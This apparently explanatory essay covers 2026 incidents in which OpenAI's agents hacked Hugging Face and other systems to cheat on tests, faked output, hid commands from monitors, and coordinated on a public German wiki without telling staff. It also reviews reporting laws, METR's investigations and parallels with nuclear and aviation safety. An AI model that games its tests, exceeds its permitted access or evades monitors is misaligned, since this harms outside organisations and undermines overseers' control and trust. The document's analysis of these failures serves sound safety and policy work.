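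OpenAI deserves credit for giving the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and for inviting them back with more data when they pointed out gaps. But it also set the limits of their work:

- It chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read came from the last week of that period.
- Several subjects were out of scope, among them the earlier incidents during training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.
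- It could remove any non-public information from their report, although the investigators wrote that, except where they noted it, nothing important to their conclusions was missing.

There was also far too much material for three people to read in the time they had, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable". METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators again, and wrote that this had affected some of their judgement calls.

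Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. They examined what the agents did, but only OpenAI has examined what its employees did, including why the test continued after 27 June.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network compared this to a plane crash in which the manufacturer limits the scope of the investigation. Fortune (2026), which reported his remark, argued for a regulator that could compel AI companies to hand over evidence.

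### The German wiki

DseWiki is a largely dormant German website for programmers that anyone can edit. OpenAI's agents used it for about two months as another message board, where they shared ways to cheat on their tasks. They made more than 15,000 edits.

*Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) describes how the activity was discovered. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader, were searching the public internet for signs of AI agents doing things they shouldn't. Nobody had tipped them off, and they had no access to OpenAI's systems. Reuters published their findings on 4 September.

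*OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied only that its lawyers had pressured anyone, though the employees had accused executives. It did not say when it had learned of the wiki. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said it had refused to answer.

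OpenAI argued in its defence that the wiki case resembled behaviour it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. The company wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards", as quoted by Gizmodo, and promised a framework within weeks.

This argument has some merit. A developer that runs millions of tests can't announce every odd result, and vandalism on a dormant wiki is much less serious than breaking into a company. But the wiki's owner would not have known to check his site from a general warning that models sometimes use unauthorised channels. Other developers would not have learned from it that agents could keep this up for two months on a public website before anyone reported it.

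The contrast with the Hugging Face case suggests that OpenAI disclosed incidents faster when someone else already knew about them. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and the break-in was also far more serious, which is a good reason to disclose it sooner. But Hugging Face had gone public and contacted the FBI before OpenAI made the connection, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent.

### Notices to more than 100 organisations

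After July, OpenAI began a broad review of what its agents had done online. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that four of them were Australian government bodies.

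It is hard to tell from the number alone how much harm the agents did. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still working through roughly 50 petabytes of data, and that Hugging Face remained the most severe case it had found. Some of the other cases may have been trivial, but the public can't tell because OpenAI published only a total and sent the details to the organisations.

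Outsiders continued to discover incidents themselves. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, points out that the Foundation had to discover and announce the incident as well as deal with it.

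### Incidents at other developers

An AI-generated summary of news coverage in the OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) describes agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaping from security tests and hacking other companies' systems.

Anthropic's main disclosure was about the two incidents that led it to pause some training in the summer. One happened during a British government test, so people outside Anthropic could find out about it. Anthropic has also let outsiders check some of its published claims about risk. METR's *Updates* lists reviews in October and November of two sections of the company's August risk report, one of them on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings.

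The best evidence that such incidents are common is a study METR published in May 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models and much private information for it. The study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped from test environments, faked results or tried to hide what they had done.

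Many of these incidents were near misses, and METR's study gave outsiders a rare chance to compare them across companies. But each company's count depends on what it recorded and chose to share, so a low count is weak evidence that it had few incidents.

### What the law requires developers to report

AI laws in California, New York and the European Union all require incident reporting. They differ most in what counts as an incident.

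| Law | Status in December 2026 | What developers must report | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; tampering with a model, theft of it or loss of control over it that kills or injures someone; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
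| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | A new office in the state's financial services department | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| AI Act (EU) | Duty in force since August 2025, enforceable by the European Commission since August 2026 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |

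The EU's code of practice adds deadlines for a first report. Developers have two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. Nolan wrongly attributes the two- and fifteen-day limits to Article 55 of the AI Act.

The Hugging Face break-in killed or injured nobody, so in California it would count as a reportable incident only if it met SB 53's definition of deception. Under that definition, a model must have used deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

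The investigators found that agents had faked some output in more than 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. However, the experiments were small, and the agents seldom seemed to be trying to fool people. The test was also meant to provoke hacking, which is not quite the same as deceiving OpenAI.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, also finds that the laws leave out serious incidents in training or testing that pose no imminent risk of catastrophe. Such near misses are the most useful incidents for a reporting system to collect.

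The EU's rules fit the Hugging Face case better, because it was a cybersecurity breach. But an unreleased research model did most of the hacking, and it is less clear how far the rules cover a model that a company never puts on the European market. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the wiki incident fits neither the code's category for security breaches nor the one for serious harm. OpenAI did send the Commission a report about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when it arrived.

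Under all three laws, the developer is the first to judge whether an incident must be reported. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company does this. Staff, users, automated monitors or the press may raise a possible incident. The company then investigates it and assesses whether any law requires a report.

This makes legal reporting depend on internal reporting. Suppose an engineer in New York sees an agent attack an outside company on 1 March, but the people who decide what is reportable hear about it on 1 April and conclude on 5 April that it qualifies. The 72 hours then run until 8 April, more than five weeks after the engineer knew. New York's shorter deadline would not reduce the month it took for the news to reach those people. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, which should be stricter, but a company could argue that it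 discovered the incident only when somebody senior understood it.

### METR's proposal for investigating root causes

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, METR proposed that developers log every case in which an agent clearly violates human intentions and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely.

Investigators would first establish what happened, including which models took part, which safeguards were on, whether the agents worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would look for the root cause, which might be a training run that had rewarded the behaviour. They would also ask whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause or only its latest symptom.

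This would require the developer to let researchers run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. Ideally the developer would also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter investigations to give the public the basic facts sooner.

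By that standard, the August investigation was one of the shorter ones. OpenAI gave the researchers transcripts and let them talk to staff, but the training incidents were out of scope, so the researchers could not trace the behaviour to its origin. OpenAI did some of that work itself and found that agents had cheated in increasingly complex ways during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had then reinforced the cheating. This finding is valuable to any company that trains models in a similar way, and an outsider should check it.

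Another proposal, from 2025, is to analyse agent incidents with methods from human factors, the study of how people's tools, surroundings and thinking lead them into error. It divides causes into features of the system, the context the agent was working in, and mistakes in its reasoning. In the Hugging Face case, the system had learned in training to be extremely persistent. The context included tasks that were probably impossible, and other agents to conspire with. The agents mistakenly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so most of the agents involved already had what they needed to pass.

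For this kind of analysis, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools an agent could use, so developers have to decide what to keep before anything goes wrong. The methods were invented to study people, and they also apply to the staff involved. An investigator could ask what the on-call staff on 27 June could see on their screens, whether they had the authority to stop the test, and what they expected to happen if they stopped it unnecessarily.

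### What a working system would still need

US law does not require developers to report near misses. A narrow legal definition of a reportable incident makes sense when failing to report one can bring a heavy penalty. A separate channel for less serious events would not need penalties, but its reports would have to go to someone developers have little reason to fear.

NASA fills that role for pilots, who get limited immunity in return for reporting their mistakes. AI developers get no such protection. Two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, state attorneys general (2026) wrote that OpenAI may have broken state and federal law and asked it to preserve its records. Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions as part of a planned Senate investigation, according to IAPP. These are reasonable responses when a company's software has broken into another company, and the pilots' scheme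 gives no immunity for accidents either. But such responses give developers less reason to voluntarily report a case like the German wiki.

Developers also lack a routine way to warn each other about their agents' behavior. They can report ordinary software flaws, and OpenAI did this well. It found on 5 July that its agents had exploited a flaw in another company's product, and it told that company the next day. The security industry has had decades to work out how to report such flaws privately and when to publish them. OpenAI's staff noticed in May that agents had started leaving each other messages, but nobody has established an equivalent way to tell Anthropic or Google about that kind of discovery.

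Finally, no independent body can open an investigation on its own authority and examine the company as well as the model. METR needs an invitation. OpenAI invited it again, and in October METR published the results of a three-week stress test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which it and a Redwood researcher found several new weaknesses. That month OpenAI also dismissed two of the employees who had helped investigate the break-in, and has only partly explained why. An investigator with legal powers could interview dismissed employees like these without the company's permission, and could ask the on-call staff why they let the test continue.

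## Whether nuclear and aviation practice fits AI development

Aviation investigators can examine a crash without the airline's permission. Some people who have worked on AI want to borrow much more than that from aviation and nuclear power. The fullest statement of this view by an insider is David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", which The Atlantic published on 3 October 2026. Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most capable models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

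His main target is what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these grow as the systems become more capable. He criticises how his former colleagues work, but describes them as smart and hard-working. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he wants AI developers to plan carefully and have several layers of safeguards, so that "the occasional and inevitable human error" cannot lead to disaster. According to a Chinese retelling of the essay, 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, he says he never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft in the air or reactors from melting down.

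OpenAI told Reuters that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also said it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). The reply is somewhat persuasive because OpenAI had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared, but it doesn't address Robinson's complaint that nobody around him had run anything dangerous before.

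Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a similar case with two colleagues in 2023. They argued that AI accidents would happen even without rivals or malicious people, and recommended a questioning attitude and the habits of high-reliability organisations. Their examples of accidents without competitive pressure included Challenger and Chernobyl. Both are awkward examples because NASA had a launch schedule to keep and the Soviet power industry had output targets, though people also make mistakes when nobody is hurrying them.

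The case for borrowing these practices has four premises:

1. AI systems can cause disasters.
2. The people who build them will sometimes make mistakes.
3. In nuclear power and aviation, layered safeguards and careful planning stop most mistakes from becoming disasters.
4. AI developers could adopt those practices.

### Mistakes and disasters

In 2019 OpenAI researchers described a coding error that had reversed the reward in a training run. Human raters had given very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write little else. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested copying the cord that Toyota factory workers pull to stop the production line, so that any rater could stop a training run.

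People disagree more about disasters. Robinson quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026, as seeing a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. That is a forecast, and no AI accident has yet caused harm on the scale of Chernobyl.

Someone who thinks human extinction is far-fetched can still accept the argument, though, because they may want to prevent an attack on a hospital. Agents that can break into Hugging Face to cheat on a test could probably break into a badly protected hospital. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and Google, warned in August 2026 of "far more widespread and sophisticated" AI-powered attacks.

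David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, raised a more practical difficulty in 2023. Safety culture usually depends on people agreeing about what the risks are. Everyone at a nuclear plant knows that the fuel must not melt, but at an AI developer one engineer may worry about biological weapons, another may worry about models that deceive their makers, and a third may think both fears are exaggerated. They could still agree on which events are unacceptable. An agent that reaches the internet without permission is a warning sign on any of these views, much as a pilot and a mechanic can both recognise a near miss without agreeing on the most likely cause of the next crash.

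### Whether the layers would hold

Layers of safeguards work well when they fail for different reasons. If a developer has three safeguards that each miss one dangerous action in ten, and they fail independently, only one action in 1,000 gets past all three. But if one dangerous action in 50 has a feature that defeats all three, about one in 48 gets through, roughly 21 times as many.

At Fukushima, one flood could disable several backup generators. AI developers may be even more exposed to this kind of shared failure, because they often use one AI model to monitor another, and two models with similar training may have the same blind spots.

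AI agents can also look for gaps in the safeguards, which a reactor can't do. During the Hugging Face incident, agents developed a way to appear to run one command while secretly running another, and the trick spread through the group. Hendrycks and his colleagues had recommended what computer security experts call a security mindset, which means imagining how an attacker would defeat a system. Nuclear plants plan for intruders too, but not for attacks by the reactor itself. In guarding against attacks by their own systems, AI developers may have more to learn from banks and spy agencies than from airlines.

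A safeguard that detects a problem must also lead someone to act. Robinson describes a later failure at OpenAI in which a monitor raised an alarm about a model in training but did not shut the model down. 新智元 reports that someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alarm. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for resolving alarms covered this run, the response took five times as long as allowed.

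### Whether people understand AI well enough

In a debate about high-reliability organisations on LessWrong, a forum popular with people interested in AI risk, one objection was that reactors and aircraft are well understood and AI models are not. Engineers can calculate the greatest load a wing should bear in service, and certification rules then require the wing to withstand one and a half times that load. Nobody can calculate how a model will behave in an unfamiliar situation, so nobody knows how large a safety margin it needs.

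Defenders of the comparison can reply that people have run dangerous machines before fully understanding them. The first large RBMK reactor had been running for about ten years when physicists measured the control-rod effect in 1983. Defenders can also reply that ignorance is a reason to be more careful. Both replies are sound, but they don't show that a particular nuclear practice would work for AI. A naval reactor crew follows a procedure strictly because somebody has worked out safe limits for each step, while an AI researcher training a new kind of model often has no such limits.

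Robinson seems to accept this. He wants developers to borrow from older industries, but also to find new scientific methods for making models choose safely when nobody is watching, and to find them before building much stronger models. Hendrycks and his colleagues likewise warned that the practices of high-reliability organisations were no panacea and would have to change to suit AI.

AI models also change too quickly to build up a long safety record. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so they eventually find even a fault that appears once in a million flights. By contrast, Robinson's 12 launches in three and a half years average one every three and a half months. Each new model may behave differently from the last, so a year of good behaviour by an old model is weak evidence of how its replacement will behave.

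### Routines, and who gets hurt

Manheim pointed out that most safety cultures develop around routines, such as checklists and drills, that deal with present dangers. AI research had few such routines. Its worst risks were also rare and in the future, and they fell mainly on other people, whereas a pilot who skips a check risks their own life. AI companies had inherited their habits from universities, where few researchers think about the dangers of their work, and from start-ups that prize speed.

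The point about routines is weaker now than in 2023. A company that launches a major model every few months repeats much of the same work, and it also starts, pauses and restarts training runs and tests. Staff could make a habit of running checks at each restart. When OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July 2026, its leaders did not know about the agents' message board, but other staff did. A restart checklist could have required leaders to ask other teams whether these agents had done anything else unexpected. Asking would have taken a few emails and might have prevented the break-in.

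His point about who gets hurt is harder to answer. The RBMK's designers worked in Moscow, hundreds of kilometres from the plant, and they seem to have felt the danger less than the people in the control room should have. Aircraft designers also rarely fly on every plane they design. But a manufacturer can't sell an airliner until a regulator approves the design, so aviation does not rely on the designers' fear of crashing.

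### What trial and error is good for

Aviation itself learned a great deal by trial and error. After two Comet jetliners broke up in flight in 1954, British investigators repeatedly pressurized a Comet fuselage in a water tank until the metal cracked. Manufacturers everywhere learned about metal fatigue from the result. A rule against flying until engineers understood everything would have prevented those crashes, but it would also have prevented most of what made later aircraft safe.

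OpenAI's trial-and-error method has worked for smaller problems too. In April 2025 the company released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. It later admitted that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it had launched the update anyway because other test results looked good. The company would have avoided the mistake if it had listened to those testers.

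How much a failure matters depends on whether anyone can undo it. If each launch has a 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one over 12 launches is 46%. That may be tolerable if a failure means that a chatbot flatters its users for three days, but almost nobody would accept it if a failure means permanent loss of control over a powerful system. To keep the chance below 1% over 12 launches, a developer would have to cut the risk of each launch about sixtyfold, to 1 in 1,200.

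Developers could test for longer before release, when errors do less harm. The Hugging Face incident shows the limits of this, because the agents broke in during an internal test of models that included an unreleased one. Holding back a launch, as OpenAI says it does when necessary, would not have prevented the break-in. The test itself needed safeguards, as Chernobyl's turbine test did.

### How borrowed practices can give false comfort

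A company can copy the paperwork of a safer industry without becoming safer. Manheim warned that where people don't care about safety, most safety measures turn into box-ticking, citing car companies that cheated on emissions tests. Hendrycks and his colleagues described "safetywashing", in which a company exaggerates what its safety work achieves.

Safety cases, the structured arguments that Jasmine Wang worked on at OpenAI, show how this can happen. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that preparing it had become a paperwork exercise because those involved assumed the aircraft, which had flown for more than thirty years, was "safe anyway".

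A safety case for an AI model could fail in the same way if its writers know the launch date before they begin. The Nimrod review also showed that a good safety case needs someone to look for reasons the system might be dangerous, and someone independent who is willing to reject the argument.

### Which practices AI developers could use now

Nuclear and aviation practices that depend on records and on people's willingness to act fit AI development fairly well, but those that depend on predicting how a machine will behave fit badly.

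| Practice | What it depends on | Fit with AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting near misses | Good records and a recipient whom staff trust | Good, because computers can log nearly everything an agent does |
| Independent investigation | Access to evidence and people | Good, because investigators can run a model again under different conditions |
| Stop authority | Leaders who tolerate false alarms | Good, although halting a large run is expensive |
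| Emergency drills | Emergencies that people can imagine beforehand | Fair, because staff can practise shutting down an agent but may not foresee its tactics |
| Strict procedures | Known safe limits | Good for granting access or restarting a test, poor for new research |
| Certification before use | Tests that predict behaviour in service | Poor so far |

Independent investigation may work better for AI than for aviation, because researchers can put a model back into much the same situation many times to see which change would have prevented a failure, whereas aviation investigators can't rerun a crash. METR has asked for independent investigations. The Decoder reports that they would include looking for the "motives" behind an agent's behaviour, which an investigator could test by changing the task and seeing whether the behaviour stops.

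The case for borrowing these practices is therefore narrower than a comparison with nuclear plants suggests. Developers have little excuse for not having a reporting system or a restart checklist, but they could adopt every practice in the table and still not know whether their next model was safe to train.

### Licences and peer inspection

Nuclear plants and airlines do not keep up these practices by goodwill alone. Outsiders can make it very costly to neglect them.

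Licensing gives a regulator the most direct power. In the United States, nobody may run a commercial reactor without a licence, and aviation requires separate approvals for an aircraft's design, the airline and the pilots. The system can fail, as it did when two Boeing 737 Max jets crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the FAA had left much of the approval work to Boeing's own employees. But the FAA could then ground every 737 Max in the United States, and it did so for 20 months.

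The AI laws in California, New York and the European Union do not require a licence to train a frontier model. China makes companies register public chatbots before release, but its checks focus heavily on what the chatbots might say.

A licensing law would have to define which models need a licence. Most proposals for international agreements classify models by the amount of computation used to train them, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). The thresholds it lists range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range, and any threshold would need regular revision as training became more efficient.

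A regulator would also need a way to judge the models. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet serve a "certification" function. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter the results, and testers can't think of every way a model might do harm. Some researchers would therefore make the developer supply evidence that its model is safe, as the managers of Columbia's mission should have done for the shuttle. Others expect governments to act only on evidence of danger, and want tests clear enough to persuade them. One suggestion is a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon.

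Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which government institutes would audit a developer's models, security and management, and could pause its work if the risk was unacceptable. Auditing the management is the most promising part for now, because even if nobody can certify the model, an auditor can check whether anyone may stop a run overnight and whether that person would keep their job. Aviation regulators similarly approve an airline as well as its planes.

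Peer inspection works differently, because the inspectors know the job and the people they inspect care about their opinion. In 1987 the US regulator shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The industry's own inspectors then told the plant's owner to change its management, which few regulators would have dared to ask for, and the owner's two top executives left in 1988.

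American power companies mostly had regional monopolies at the time, so they could show each other their plants without losing customers. AI developers compete directly and guard their methods, but rivalry does not rule out cooperation. Airlines compete and still share safety data, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for signs of misbehaviour and published the results. Letting a rival test a public model is easier, however, than letting its engineers watch how staff respond to an alarm. METR comes closer to this kind of observation when a developer invites it in.

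### Insurance and shared liability

American nuclear operators also share the cost of each other's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute, up to roughly $160 million for each reactor. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe about $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant, which gives it a reason to support strict inspections. The law also caps the industry's total payment, which protects operators from the full cost of a very large accident.

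AI developers have no shared fund of this kind, and ordinary liability gives them too little incentive to prevent the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. It would save money by skipping a $20 billion precaution that removed the risk, although everyone else would want it to take the precaution.

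Insurers could encourage developers to prevent smaller accidents by charging careful ones less, as they do with nuclear plants. To set those premiums, they first need a rough estimate of how often accidents happen and how large they are. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers wanted permission from American regulators to exclude AI claims from some policies, so at least some insurers would rather avoid these risks than price them.

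A shared fund might suit AI better than ordinary insurance because it does not require anyone to predict the risk accurately. If each developer had to help pay for accidents at the others, they would all want to know how the most careless one worked. They might also want to hide its failures, so the fund's inspectors would have to report to a regulator as well as to the developers.

AI developers face outside pressure mainly from lawsuits, bad publicity, a few disclosure laws and evaluators they have invited. These pressures influenced OpenAI in 2026, but mostly after its agents had caused trouble. According to 新智元, Robinson concluded that the push for safety had to come from outside the companies. The history of nuclear power supports him, since American operators created their inspection body only after the Three Mile Island accident, when they feared that another one might close the whole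 industry.

### When AI agents stay silent

Safety culture assumes that the people doing the work may notice a danger and report it. AI agents now do much of the work at AI developers. Axios reports that of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board in the Hugging Face incident, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did.

Many of the agents had recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope", but that they should continue because the task was impossible and there were "peers doing it". Agents also asked one another what was allowed. When one proposed using its stolen access to contact a real person, another vetoed this as social engineering, meaning manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent obeyed. The veto may have prevented some harm, but the agents were deciding the limits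 of an attack without asking any human.

This looks like the diffusion of responsibility among the people who saw the ice at Dryden, though the resemblance may be superficial. The flight attendant feared looking stupid and doubted that her managers would support her. An AI agent has no career or shares to lose, and its written reasoning may not reveal what produced its behaviour. Immunity and anonymous reporting work by removing the fear of punishment, so they would probably have little effect on it.

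The number of agents made surprisingly little difference to whether any of them alerted staff. If each had independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that all 1,200 would stay silent would have been about 6 in a million. So either each agent's chance was far below 1%, or their decisions were not independent. Both are likely, because the agents had similar training and read the same messages. A thousand copies of one model may provide little more than one chance that someone will object, whereas a thousand sailors on an aircraft carrier provide many separate chances because they have different backgrounds.

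Training can discourage reporting without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent scores 1 for passing a test and 0 for anything else, and the task is impossible to do honestly. Cheating has a 5% chance of success, so it scores 0.05 on average, while stopping to alert staff scores 0. Over many attempts, training will favour cheating. If a report scored 0.2, reporting would be better than cheating, but an agent with a 10% chance of solving a hard problem honestly would also score higher by falsely reporting that it was impossible. Staff would therefore have to check the reports and reward only the accurate ones.

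Models can speak up, sometimes too readily. In May 2025 Anthropic reported on tests that gave its model Claude Opus 4 powerful tools and instructions to act boldly. In these tests, the model sometimes emailed journalists or the authorities about apparent wrongdoing by its users. A model may misread the evidence, and a false accusation could ruin someone. An agent therefore needs a specific place to send its concerns, where a person can check them before anyone outside hears. It also needs permission to stop work while it waits.

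Developers could measure whether this works by planting a problem in a test, such as a message from another agent suggesting cheating, and counting how often agents alert staff. The results would be more useful than a survey of human employees, because the developer would know exactly what each agent had seen. The results would still be uncertain, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than at work. Developers would also need monitors that don't depend on an agent's honesty, much as Chinese airlines download flight data instead of waiting for pilots to report a bad landing.

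Human staff still have to respond to an agent's warning. OpenAI's on-call staff had already let the test continue after the security alert of 27 June. A message from one of the agents might have changed their minds if it had explained what the others were doing, but without that explanation it would have been another alarm for them to dismiss.
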